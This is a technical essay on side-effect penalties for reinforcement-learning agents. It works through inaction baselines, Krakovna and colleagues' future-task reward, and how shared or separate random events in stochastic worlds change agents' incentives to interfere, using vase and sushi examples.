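There is an interference incentive if some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ has $W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$, meaning that an agent with no task could earn more by departing from the default than by following it.

To illustrate the definition, take the small world with two states, $x_0$ ("dish on the belt") and $x_1$ ("dish eaten"). The default action $a$ lets the diner eat, action $b$ keeps the dish on the belt, and nothing leads back from $x_1$. Take $\gamma = 0.9$, $\lambda = 1$ and equal odds for the two goals. In $x_0$ one goal is zero steps away and the other is one step away, so the average value is $(1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95$. In $x_1$ it is $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$. An agent that stays in $x_0$ forever earns $0.1 \times 0.95$ at each step, for a discounted total of 0.95. An agent that follows the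 default earns $0.095$ at the first step and a discounted $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ over all later steps, for a total of 0.545. Keeping the dish from the diner is worth more, so there is an interference incentive. At this discount factor, the incentive would vanish only if the goal "dish eaten" were at least ten times as likely as the goal "dish on the belt".

The definition concerns only what an agent without a task would do. Daniel Filan pointed out on AXRP that it does not rank the other policies, and Krakovna agreed that this was a gap. An agent with a task has to depart from the default, and in the restaurant it might walk to the goal with or without knocking the dish off the belt. An auxiliary reward of 0 everywhere would satisfy the definition, because all policies would score the same, but it would give the agent no reason to avoid knocking the dish off on the way.

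### A reference agent that did nothing

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues reward the agent for a future goal only to the extent that a reference agent, which did nothing during the current task, could also reach it. At time $T$ the agent is in $s_T$. Following the baseline policy from the start for the same number of steps gives the reference agent's state, $s'_T$. Now both hypothetically set off for $g_i$, each by its own best route. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the reward of 1 comes when both are there. If $M = \max(N_i(s_T),\, N_i(s'_T))$ is the number of steps the slower one needs, the value of goal $i$ is

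$$V_i^*(s_T, s'_T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{M}\right],$$

which replaces $V_i^*(s_T)$ in the auxiliary reward.

In a deterministic world, the agent needs a fixed number of steps $n$ to reach a given goal, and the reference agent needs $n'$. The slower one determines the reward, which is $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$, the smaller of $\gamma^n$ and $\gamma^{n'}$. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the reference agent needs 2 steps ($0.9^2 = 0.81$), and the agent needs 4 ($0.9^4 = 0.6561$). The reward is then 0.6561. If the agent needed only 1 step, it would have to wait for the reference agent and would get 0.81 instead of 0.9, so it gains nothing by being closer to the goal than the reference agent. If the diner has eaten the reference agent's dish, $n'$ is infinite for every goal involving the dish. The reward for those goals is 0 whatever the agent does, so it has nothing to gain by taking the dish.

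For the goal at 2 and 4 steps, the corresponding relative reachability penalty is $\max(0.81 - 0.6561,\, 0) = 0.1539$. The reward and the penalty add up to 0.81, the reference agent's own value. This holds for any goal, because $\min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'}) = \gamma^{n'} - \max(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^n,\, 0)$. Averaging over all the equally likely goals gives

$$\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s_T,s'_T) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} R(s'_T;s) \;-\; d_{RR}(s_T;s'_T).$$

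The first term on the right depends only on the baseline state. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the agent cannot influence that term, so maximizing the reward at a given time means minimizing relative reachability. Krakovna told Filan it was reassuring to arrive back at a measure she had first chosen by intuition.

The match has two limits. With the stepwise baseline, $s'_T$ depends on the agent's earlier actions, so the agent could raise the first term by saving the dish, and the incentive to interfere would return. The weights also differ, since the future-task reward is multiplied by $1-\gamma$ until the task ends, whereas the 2018 penalty applies in full at every step, which gives the agent an additional reason to finish quickly.

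### Why doing nothing is optimal

The 2020 paper proves that, in a deterministic environment, this reward creates no interference incentive. Let $\pi$ be any policy, passing through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, while the baseline policy passes through $s'_0, s'_1, s'_2, \dots$ from the same starting state. Assume that the current task never ends, so that $D$ is always $1-\gamma$. Without a task reward, the value of $\pi$ is the discounted sum of its auxiliary rewards:

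$$W_\pi(s_0) = \sum_{T=0}^{\infty} \gamma^T\, r_{\text{aux}}(s_T, s'_T).$$

Writing out the auxiliary reward gives

$$W_\pi(s_0) = \sum_{T=0}^{\infty} \gamma^T (1-\gamma)\lambda \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s_T, s'_T).$$

Because the world is deterministic, each value is a single power of $\gamma$:

$$W_\pi(s_0) = \sum_{T=0}^{\infty} \gamma^T (1-\gamma)\lambda \sum_i F(i)\, \gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\, N_i(s'_T))}.$$

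The larger of two numbers is never smaller than either of them, and a larger exponent never increases a power of $\gamma$, since $\gamma$ is below 1. Replacing the maximum with the reference agent's number of steps can therefore only raise the sum:

$$W_\pi(s_0) \le \sum_{T=0}^{\infty} \gamma^T (1-\gamma)\lambda \sum_i F(i)\, \gamma^{N_i(s'_T)}.$$

An agent that had followed the baseline policy would be in $s'_T$. It and the reference agent would both need $N_i(s'_T)$ steps, so neither would wait, and $\gamma^{N_i(s'_T)} = V_i^*(s'_T, s'_T)$. Each time step on the right-hand side therefore contributes $\gamma^T\, r_{\text{aux}}(s'_T, s'_T)$, which is what the agent would have earned at that step by following the baseline policy. The contributions from all time steps add up to $W_{\pi'}(s_0)$.

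So $W_\pi(s_0) \le W_{\pi'}(s_0)$ for every policy $\pi$, and an agent with no task can't do better than by doing nothing. If $\pi$ itself picks actions at random, the inequality holds for each sequence of states it might produce, so it also holds on average.

In the two-state restaurant, an agent that keeps the dish on the belt now gets nothing for the goal "dish on the belt", because the reference agent can't reach it. For "dish eaten" it gets 0.9, because it is one step behind the reference agent. It averages 0.45 per step instead of the 0.5 it would get under the default. Its total falls from 0.95 to 0.5, below the 0.545 for letting the diner eat.

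This result depends on the assumption that the task never ends. Suppose that for the first five time steps both agents could reach some goal involving the dish in two steps, and that afterwards neither could. With $\lambda = 1$ and this as the only goal, doing nothing earns $0.81 \times (1 - 0.9^5)$, or about 0.33. If the agent could instead end the task after one step, $D$ would be 1 at that point, and it would earn $0.1 \times 0.81 + 0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.81$, so it would have a reason to finish before the diner does. Ending the task early is a milder fault than taking the dish, but the incentive to do so counts as an interference incentive under the definition.

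A NeurIPS referee for the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues objected that the approach needs the best policy for every possible goal. The referee thought that anyone who had all those policies would probably also have one that avoids side effects. That conclusion doesn't follow, because an agent could know how to reach every state without any indication of which ones people want it to avoid. Learning how to reach every state is a real difficulty, though, and it showed up in the experiments.

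### What happened in the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested four auxiliary rewards on five gridworlds. Sushi is the restaurant environment, changed so that interfering with the dish takes a longer route than leaving it alone. Vase has no conveyor belt this time, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Box is the same as before. The last two are Soko-coin boards. One has two boxes and two coins, and the other has three of each. On both, the agent can collect the coins faster by pushing boxes into places it can't get them out of.

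The exact agents kept a separate value for every state and goal. The others estimated these values with a small neural network that took a state and a goal as input. When choosing the weight, the researchers required exact agents to earn the full task reward and network agents at least 90% of it. They averaged results over the last 1,000 episodes, with 10 random seeds for the exact agents and 50 for the networks. The table gives interferences per episode for Sushi and side effects per episode for the rest.

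| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

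The baseline made a difference only on Sushi, the one board where something moves without the agent. There it removed the interference completely for the exact agents and almost completely for the networks. The reward for being able to return failed wherever the task required an irreversible step, including picking up a coin, which disappears once collected.

The proof covers only the exact reward, so the remaining 0.05 on Sushi doesn't contradict it. But the exact method ran out of memory with three boxes, where the network agents still caused about one side effect per episode. In larger environments, a designer would have to use an approximation, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

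### Where the argument uses determinism

The general formula for $V_i^*(s_T, s'_T)$ averages over chance events, so one can also write down the future-task reward for a stochastic world. But the proof and much of the machinery around it depend on determinism in four places.

- There is a single baseline state at each time. Following $\pi'$ from $s_0$ for $T$ steps always leads to the same $s'_T$, so the agent and the baseline policy face the same reference agent. This also requires a baseline policy that doesn't choose at random, which is true of doing nothing.
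- Each goal is a fixed number of steps away. This turns the average into a single power of $\gamma$, and it also ensures that two agents setting out from the same state arrive together. If their journeys could differ by chance, even an agent that had done nothing might have to wait for its reference agent.
- The 2018 agents learned reachability through shortest-path updates. After seeing a move from one state to another, Krakovna and colleagues had the agent join it to the routes it already knew and treat the combined route as always available. Suppose a door opens on one try in ten. After one success, the agent would record the far side as one step away, with a reachability of 0.9 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The true value, allowing for failed attempts, is about 0.47.
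- The recursive rollouts need a single next state $I(s)$ at every step, so the 2018 agents could not use them in the off-switch gridworld. For stepwise results there, the 2018 paper refers readers to Turner and colleagues, whose rollouts are not recursive.

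## Four ways to compare futures when outcomes vary

In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a room where, if the agent does nothing, a vase ends up whole 90% of the time and broken 10% of the time. A designer who uses inaction as the baseline must decide how to compare the actual vase with these two possibilities.

The inaction baseline that Krakovna and colleagues tested in 2018 is meant to cancel out events the agent did not cause. In a stochastic world, this works for a particular visit only if the visitor behaves the same way in both futures. If the visitor stumbles in only one, the vases end up different even though the agent did not cause the difference.

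### The four definitions

Let $B$ be 1 if the vase ends up broken under the agent's policy and 0 if it stays whole. Let $B'$ be the same for a future in which the agent does nothing. The deviation is 1 if the vase is broken in one future and whole in the other, and 0 if the two futures match.

- The same-chance comparison sets the actual outcome against what this visitor would have done had the agent stood still. The average penalty is $P(B \neq B')$, with the same stumble, or the same lack of one, in both futures.
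- The separate-run comparison also has the penalty $P(B \neq B')$, but $B'$ comes from a different visit with the same odds. Whether the visitor stumbles on one visit is independent of the other.
- The distribution comparison uses the probabilities of all the outcomes. One common distance is half the sum of the differences, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x \mid \pi) - P(x \mid \varnothing)|$, where $x$ runs over the outcomes, $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\varnothing$ is doing nothing.
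- The expected-value comparison gives each outcome a value $V$, here 1 for a whole vase and 0 for a broken one, and compares the averages: $|\mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi] - \mathbb{E}[V \mid \varnothing]|$.

Lindner and colleagues describe the distribution comparison in general form, as a divergence between the probability of a state given the agent's actions and its probability given the baseline actions. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* uses a yes-or-no version that only requires the two distributions to differ.

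Attainable utility compares expected values. It uses Q-values, where the Q-value of an action is the average total reward an agent can expect after taking it. Naiff and Goel point out that the baseline is therefore not random even when the environment is. The penalty in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* also starts from the Q-value of the chosen action minus the Q-value of doing nothing.

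The first two definitions are easy to confuse because they share a formula. For example, Naiff and Goel define one impact measure as the expected largest difference in features between the actual state and a baseline state, which may be random. They don't specify whether the same chance events produce both states. If "vase whole" is the only feature, doing nothing has an impact of 0 with shared chance events and 0.18 with separate ones.

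### Four policies in the room with the vase

The figure of 0.18 comes from a worked comparison of four policies. The room and the 10% chance come from a paper by Krakovna and colleagues, but the policies and the calculated penalties below are new.

An agent can do nothing, guard the vase so that it never breaks, or smash it before the visitor arrives. The fourth policy, "swap", requires an agent that can predict when a visitor will stumble. It saves the vase whenever the visitor would have knocked it over, and otherwise smashes it with probability 1/9. Since $0.9 \times 1/9 = 0.1$, the vase breaks on 10% of visits, the same rate as when the agent does nothing, but never on the same visits.

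| Policy | Vase breaks | Same-chance | Separate-run | Distribution | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Guard | 0% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Break | 100% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Swap | 10% | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

The same-chance column shows the fraction of visits on which the agent changes what happens to the vase. Doing nothing never changes the outcome. Guarding changes it on the 10% of visits when the visitor would have broken the vase, and breaking changes it on the other 90%. Swapping saves the vase on 10% of visits and smashes it on another 10%, for a total of 0.2.

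For the separate-run column, let $q$ be the probability that the vase breaks under the agent's policy. The two vases differ if the actual one breaks and the other doesn't, or the reverse, so the penalty is

$$q \times 0.9 + (1-q) \times 0.1.$$

Doing nothing has $q = 0.1$, which gives a penalty of $0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18$. Swapping has the same $q$, so it has the same penalty. Guarding has $q = 0$ and a penalty of 0.1, and breaking has $q = 1$ and a penalty of 0.9.

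The distribution column compares each action's probabilities with those under inaction, which are 0.1 for "broken" and 0.9 for "whole". Doing nothing and swapping give the same probabilities, so their distance is 0. Guarding gives 0 and 1, so its distance is $\frac{1}{2}(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1$. Breaking gives 1 and 0, so its distance is $\frac{1}{2}(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.9$.

For the last column, the average value under inaction is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. Doing nothing and swapping also average 0.9, guarding averages 1 and breaking averages 0, so their differences from inaction are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9. This column matches the distribution column because, with only two outcomes, the average determines the probabilities. With three or more outcomes, different distributions can have the same average.

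### Why the swap looks different in the first column

Only the same-chance comparison distinguishes swapping from doing nothing, because the other three penalties depend on the policy only through $q$. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proves a result that explains the difference. It defines harm and benefit case by case, comparing what happened to someone with what would have happened under a default action. The expected utility of an action minus that of the default then equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. Swapping has a benefit of 0.1 from the vases it saves and a harm of 0.1 from the vases it smashes, and these cancel. The same-chance penalty adds them instead. People disagree about whether a designer should care about the swap, given that equally many vases survive.

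Breakage rates alone don't determine the penalties in the same-chance column, just as cure rates alone don't determine a harm rate. Doing nothing and swapping both leave the vase broken on 10% of visits, but their penalties are 0 and 0.2. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, favour comparing expected utilities, which researchers can calculate from clinical trials without knowing how each patient would have fared under the other treatment. The same-chance comparison requires keeping the visitor's behaviour fixed while changing the agent's, which is much easier in a simulator than in a real room.

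### Forcing the likelier outcome

In the separate-run column, doing nothing has a penalty of 0.18 and guarding the vase has a penalty of 0.1. An agent with no task would therefore guard the vase, which is the kind of interference the inaction baseline was supposed to prevent.

This happens because the penalty for doing nothing includes the ordinary variation between visits. An untouched vase matches the vase from a separate visit 82% of the time ($0.81$ for both whole plus $0.01$ for both broken). A guarded vase is always whole, so it matches 90% of the time. Guarding removes the variation from the agent's own visit but not from the other one.

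The same calculation works for any probability $p$ that the visitor breaks the vase. The separate-run penalty for a policy that breaks it with probability $q$ is

$$q(1-p) + (1-q)p = p + q(1-2p).$$

Doing nothing means $q = p$, which gives a penalty of $2p(1-p)$. Guarding gives $p$, and breaking gives $1-p$. For a fixed $p$ the penalty is linear in $q$, so it is lowest at one end of the range. Guarding has the lowest penalty if $p$ is below one half, and breaking does if $p$ is above one half, so the agent reduces its penalty by forcing whichever outcome was already more likely.

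With a clumsy visitor who breaks the vase 90% of the time, the penalty for doing nothing is still 0.18, but the penalty for guarding the vase is now 0.9 and the penalty for breaking it is only 0.1. The agent would smash the vase before the visitor reached it. At $p = 0.5$, all three policies have a penalty of 0.5, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. Guarding reduces the penalty by $2p(1-p) - p = p(1-2p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.25$, where the penalty falls from 0.375 to 0.25. When $p$ is 0 or 1, the penalty for doing nothing is 0, so the problem does not appear in tests in deterministic gridworlds.

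With more outcomes, the agent still has an incentive to force one. If outcome $k$ has probability $p_k$ under inaction, the penalty is $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$ for doing nothing and $1 - p_k$ for forcing outcome $k$. The sum of squares never exceeds the largest $p_k$, so forcing the most likely outcome never gets a larger penalty than doing nothing, and it gets a smaller one unless all the possible outcomes are equally likely. Suppose a visitor leaves an umbrella in the stand 60% of the time, on a chair 30% of the time and on the floor 10% of the time. The penalty is $1 - (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54$ for leaving the umbrella alone and 0.4 for always moving it to the stand.

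Quantities that vary continuously behave similarly. Suppose the deviation is the squared difference between two room temperatures, and the temperature varies randomly with variance $\sigma^2$. The average deviation between two separate runs without the agent is $2\sigma^2$. An agent that holds the temperature at its mean reduces this to $\sigma^2$, so it halves its penalty by preventing a natural fluctuation.

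### What the deviation measure and the weight can do

So far the deviation has counted differences from the baseline in both directions. Relative reachability counts only losses, so in this room it would penalise the agent only when the actual vase is broken and the baseline vase is whole. If the penalty in that case is 1, the expected penalty with separate runs is $q(1-p)$, which is $p(1-p)$ for doing nothing, $1-p$ for breaking the vase and 0 for guarding it. The agent no longer has a reason to smash a vase that a clumsy visitor would probably break anyway, but it now has a reason to guard the vase at every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. In the original room, the penalty for doing nothing is 0.09. Under the same-chance comparison, a losses-only measure gives 0 for both doing nothing and guarding, so it neither encourages nor discourages guarding.

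In a room this simple, a moderate penalty weight can make the agent walk round the vase without also making it guard the vase. Suppose the agent uses the measure that counts both kinds of difference and loses 2 points by walking round the vase, as in the kitchen example. Breaking the vase raises the separate-run penalty from 0.18 to 0.9, so the agent takes the detour if $0.72\lambda$ exceeds 2, which requires a weight above about 2.8. Guarding lowers the penalty by 0.08. If guarding takes time worth 1 point, the agent guards only at weights above 12.5, so any weight between 2.8 and 12.5 gives the desired behaviour.

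The range disappears when one easy action removes many sources of chance at once. Suppose the house contains a hundred objects, each with a 10% chance of being knocked over by visitors, and the deviation counts the objects that differ. Locking the front door then lowers the penalty by $100 \times 0.08 = 8$ per unit of weight. At a weight of 2.8, the reduction is 22.4 points, so a weight high enough to make the agent walk round one vase would also make it lock everybody out.

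### Too few samples

A distribution comparison can have the same fault if the designer estimates the distributions from too few runs. With one run from each future, each estimated distribution puts all its weight on a single outcome. The distance between them is 1 if the outcomes differ and 0 if they match, which is the same as the separate-run comparison.

The fault shrinks as the number of runs grows. In the room with the vase, the estimated distance for doing nothing averages about 0.1 with ten runs of each future, no better than the 0.1 for guarding. With 1,000 runs of each, the distance for doing nothing falls to about 0.011, while the distance for guarding stays at 0.1.

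*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) reports a residue of this kind in a benchmark. SafeLife is a grid game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. Some levels contain "spawners", which create new cells at random. To score an agent's side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley take 1,000 states from after the end of its run and 1,000 from a run without it, and compare the average density of each type of cell at each position. Two samples taken without the agent are identical on deterministic levels, but on levels with spawners they differ by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly varying cells. This gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of sampled states.

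### The same failure in the future-task reward

Krakovna and colleagues proved that the future-task reward creates no interference incentives in deterministic worlds, but it fails in the same way if the agent and its reference agent face separate chance events. Suppose the goal is "vase intact". After the visit, an agent is zero steps from the goal if its vase is whole and can never reach it if the vase is broken. The reward for the goal is therefore the probability that both agents have a whole vase.

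With separate draws, an agent that does nothing has an intact vase with probability 0.9, and the reference agent independently has one with the same probability. The reward is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. An agent that guards the vase always keeps it intact, so its reward is $1 \times 0.9 = 0.90$.

With shared chance events, an agent that does nothing has a whole vase on exactly the visits when the reference agent has one, so its reward is 0.90. An agent that guards the vase also gets 0.90, because saving its vase adds no reward on the 10% of visits when the reference agent's vase is broken.

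The full reward also includes the goal "vase broken", which an agent with a whole vase can reach in one step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this goal is worth 1 if both vases are already broken and 0.9 otherwise. The results are as follows, again as new calculations:

| | Goal "vase intact" | Goal "vase broken" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws, do nothing | 0.81 | 0.901 | 0.8555 |
| Separate draws, guard | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
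| Shared chance, do nothing | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.905 |
| Shared chance, guard | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If nothing else changes after the visit, the agent keeps earning in proportion to these averages at every later step. With separate draws, guarding therefore has a higher total value than doing nothing even without a task, which meets the 2020 definition of an interference incentive. With shared chance events, doing nothing has the higher total.

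With separate draws, the proof fails at the step that requires an agent following the baseline policy to reach the upper limit on its reward. This limit is the reference agent's own value for the goal, which is 0.90 for "vase intact", and it still holds on average. But the agent following the baseline policy may be in a different state from the reference agent, so it earns only 0.81, and guarding can earn the remaining 0.09. When the two agents share the same chance events, they are in the same state again and the step holds.

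### Chance during the imagined future task

Sharing the visitor's behaviour is not enough if the imagined future task also involves chance. In the earlier example, a door opens on one try in ten, and here the goal is on the far side. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this goal has a value of about 0.47 for an agent on its own. If the agent and the reference agent instead face identical doors that open independently, the reward comes when the slower one gets through.

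For any two arrival times $N$ and $N'$, $\gamma^{\max(N,N')} + \gamma^{\min(N,N')} = \gamma^N + \gamma^{N'}$. The chance that at least one agent gets through on a given try is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, so the average for the faster agent is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\min(N,N')}\right] = \frac{0.19 \times 0.9}{1 - 0.81 \times 0.9} \approx 0.63.$$

The average for the slower one is then about $0.474 + 0.474 - 0.631 = 0.317$.

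If the agent had wedged its door open during the current task, it would get through on the first try, wait only for the reference agent, and earn about 0.47 instead of 0.32. An agent with no task would therefore have a reason to wedge doors open, even if nothing random happened before the future task began. If both agents had the same luck with their doors, they would arrive together and earn 0.47 without wedging.

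### What the published algorithm draws

The pseudocode that Krakovna and colleagues published in 2020 uses separate draws from the transition function for the agent's next state and the reference agent's next state, both in the current task and in the imagined future task. Their closed formula for the value of a goal likewise multiplies the probability that the agent needs $n$ steps by the probability that the reference agent needs $n'$, which is correct only if the two journeys are independent. If applied as written to the room with the visitor, the algorithm would give 0.81 for doing nothing and 0.90 for guarding.

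In the appendix to the same paper, Krakovna and colleagues instead want the baseline policy to be optimal for every deterministic version of the stochastic environment. Fixing the random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its chance events, gives one such version. They suggest refining the definition of interference accordingly and leave the stochastic case to future work. Their experiments could not expose the mismatch because they used deterministic boards, where separate draws always agree.

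Changing the two lines that draw the next states would not be enough for the agents in those experiments, because they had no exact model of inaction. They estimated the reference agent's next state by sampling from their own past experience of doing nothing, and assumed that nothing would change in states where they had no such experience. In the room with the vase, such a sample would come from an earlier visitor, so they would again be comparing separate runs.

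## Holding chance events fixed between the two futures

The penalty for doing nothing that arises when the two futures are run separately disappears if chance events affect the visitor the same way in the actual future and in the baseline. But when the agent acts differently in the two futures, it is hard to define what "the same way" means, and then to compute it.

### Judging interference one seed at a time

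Under the refined definition that Krakovna and colleagues suggest, there is an interference incentive if doing nothing is not the best policy from the starting state, given the random seed. Write $u$ for all the chance events that a seed produces, and $W_\pi(s_0;u)$ for the discounted auxiliary reward of policy $\pi$ in the world with those events. An auxiliary reward then creates no interference incentive if

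$$W_\pi(s_0;u) \le W_{\pi'}(s_0;u) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every } u,$$

where $\pi'$ is the baseline policy of doing nothing.

The environment is deterministic for a given $u$, so the 2020 proof carries over to the future-task reward, provided that the agent and the reference agent also face the same chance events in the imagined future task.

A reward can satisfy the definition on average and still fail it for particular seeds. Suppose the visitor stumbles and would break the vase on 10% of seeds. Guarding the vase lowers the reward by 0.2 on every visit and adds 1 on the visits when the vase would have broken. Guarding then loses 0.1 on average, so doing nothing looks optimal. But on the seeds with a stumble, guarding gains 0.8, so an agent that noticed the visitor swaying in the doorway would have a reason to guard the vase.

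Krakovna and colleagues also write that it is unclear how to do this in practice outside simulated environments. A real room has no random seed that anyone can reset. A designer can instead build a model in which chance is a separate input, and hold that input fixed.

### Chance as an input to the model

A structural causal model of a decision process has the form

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t),$$

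where the noise term $U_t$ contains all the randomness. An intervention changes the action and leaves the noise alone, so the same $U_t$ can produce both the actual future and the inaction future.

Before the agent acts, nobody knows the noise, so the designer averages over it. If $S^{\pi}(U)$ is the state that follows from the agent's policy and $S^{\varnothing}(U)$ is the state that follows from doing nothing, the expected penalty is

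$$\mathbb{E}_{U}\left[d\left(S^{\pi}(U);\, S^{\varnothing}(U)\right)\right].$$

Once the agent has acted, the outcome provides evidence about the noise. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) describes how to infer which values of the noise are compatible with what happened, replace the action, and rerun the functions with the inferred noise.

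In the room with the vase, let $U$ be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and suppose the visitor stumbles into the table if $U$ is below 0.1. Consider the earlier case where the agent has already smashed the vase. If the visitor passes well clear of the table, $U$ was at least 0.1, so the deviation is 1. If the visitor stumbles into it, $U$ was below 0.1, so the deviation is 0. If nobody watched the visitor, every value of $U$ is still equally likely, so the expected deviation is 0.9.

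Over many watched visits, the deviation averages the same 0.9. Oberst and Sontag prove that this agreement holds generally for rewards. Inferring the noise from each observed episode, computing the reward another policy would have received in that episode, and averaging over episodes gives the other policy's ordinary expected reward. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) treats this agreement as a requirement for any well-defined method of counterfactual inference. If the model is right, a designer can therefore penalize the agent case by case without changing the average penalty.

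### When the same seed stops matching

Even in a simulator, where the designer can see the noise, running the simulation with and without the agent on the same seed often fails to hold chance events fixed. A standard random number generator produces one long list of numbers, and the program takes the next one whenever it needs one. If an action uses an extra number, every later chance event gets a different number from the one it would have had otherwise.

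Suppose the list begins 0.62, 0.05, 0.71, and the visitor breaks the vase on any number below 0.1. If the agent stays still, the visitor gets 0.62 and the vase survives. If the agent crosses the room, the simulator first takes a number to decide whether the agent's wheel slips. That uses up 0.62, so the visitor gets 0.05 and breaks the vase. The comparison then counts the breakage as the agent's impact, even though crossing the room only changed which number the visitor got.

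With this error, the agent has an incentive to interfere only once it moves. An agent that never moves uses no extra random numbers, so its run matches the baseline and its penalty is 0. An agent that has to cross the room puts the two runs out of step. After that, the penalty compares runs with separate chance events, which gives the agent a reason to guard the vase. A designer who tested the simulator only with an idle agent would find no interference incentive, but one would appear when the agent was given a task.

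Buffalo (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, analyses this problem in agent-based models, which researchers use to estimate the effects of treatments by simulating many individuals. Reusing a seed works only if each event uses the same position in the list of random numbers in both runs, and any change in the program's path breaks that match. Buffalo argues that this does more than add noise to the estimates, because the program no longer has the causal structure the modeller intended.

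The remedy is to tie each random number to an event instead of a position in the sequence. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) gives every type of decision in a simulation its own random number generator. A disease model, for example, would have one generator for whether a person becomes infected and another for how long the incubation period lasts. The program seeds each generator by converting the decision's unique name into a number and adding it to the user's seed. Two runs with the same seed therefore draw from the same sequence of random numbers for a given decision, even if one run makes extra decisions of other types.

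When many individuals share one stream, their draws also have to stay matched within it. Buffalo gives each event its own random number, using generators that compute the number directly from an identifier. The number for "visitor 3, first pass by the table" is then the same in every run, whatever else has happened. In the example, the slipping wheel would have its own number, and the visitor would get 0.62 in both runs.

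Someone still has to decide which events count as the same in both futures. If the agent delays the visitor by a minute, a key based on the visitor preserves the stumble, while a key based on the time of day makes a new random draw. The programs differ in this way even though both produce stumbles on 10% of visits. Matching keys also cannot keep two runs similar in chaotic worlds, where a small difference in one event alters many later ones.

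### What the frequencies leave open

Choosing a key raises the same difficulty as the cure rates did. Frequencies limit the possible answers about what would have happened in a single case, but they do not determine which one is correct.

Let the vase break with probability $p$ if the agent does nothing and $q$ if it crosses the room. There are four kinds of visit: the vase breaks either way, it survives either way, it breaks only if the agent crosses, or it breaks only if the agent stays still. Let $x$ be the probability of the first kind. The vase then breaks only under crossing with probability $q-x$ and only under inaction with probability $p-x$, so the two outcomes differ with probability

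$$P(B \neq B') = p + q - 2x.$$

Experiments can measure $p$ and $q$, but not $x$. All that is known about $x$ is that no kind of visit can have a negative probability. It is therefore at most the smaller of $p$ and $q$, and at least $p+q-1$ or 0, whichever is larger. Putting in these extremes gives

$$|p-q| \;\le\; P(B \neq B') \;\le\; \min(p+q,\; 2-p-q).$$

With $p = q = 0.1$, the probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Two simple models give the minimum and maximum. In both, $U$ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the vase breaks under inaction when $U$ is below 0.1.

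- In the first model, crossing the room also breaks the vase when $U$ is below 0.1. The agent makes no difference to any visit, and the deviation is 0.
- In the second model, crossing breaks the vase when $U$ is above 0.9. Careless visitors notice the moving agent and take more care, while an equal number of nervous visitors are startled by it and stumble. The agent changes what happens on a fifth of visits, and the deviation is 0.2.

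Under either model, a researcher could record a million visits of each type and find breakages on 10% of them. At a penalty weight of 10, the agent loses no points for crossing in one model and 2 points in the other, which is as many as it lost by taking the detour in the kitchen example.

The width of the range is twice the smallest of $p$, $q$, $1-p$ and $1-q$. It is greatest when both probabilities are one half, where the deviation could be anything from 0 to 1, and it is zero when the outcome of either action is certain. Guarding and smashing the vase therefore have exact penalties of 0.1 and 0.9 in the earlier comparison of policies.

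Doing nothing has a deviation of 0 under every causal model, so an agent without a task has no reason to interfere under any of them. The models disagree about what to charge an agent that has to act, which is the case a designer usually cares about. (Whether one of the models is true of a real visitor, or there is no fact to find, is a further question.)

### Assumptions that pick out one model

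Monotonicity is the usual assumption when there are two outcomes. It means that if crossing the room makes breakage more likely on average, crossing never saves a vase that would otherwise have broken. The model "the vase breaks when $U$ is below the breakage probability" has this property, because raising the probability adds visits in which the vase breaks and removes none. In the vase example, monotonicity gives the lower end of the range, $|p-q|$.

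With two outcomes, comparing the distributions also gives $|p-q|$. Assuming monotonicity therefore rules out the cases where the same-chance comparison would have found an additional effect, such as the startled visitors. Oberst and Sontag call the assumption plausible but untestable. It seems plausible for a floor that the agent has made slippery, but much less so for people, who can respond to the same robot in opposite ways.

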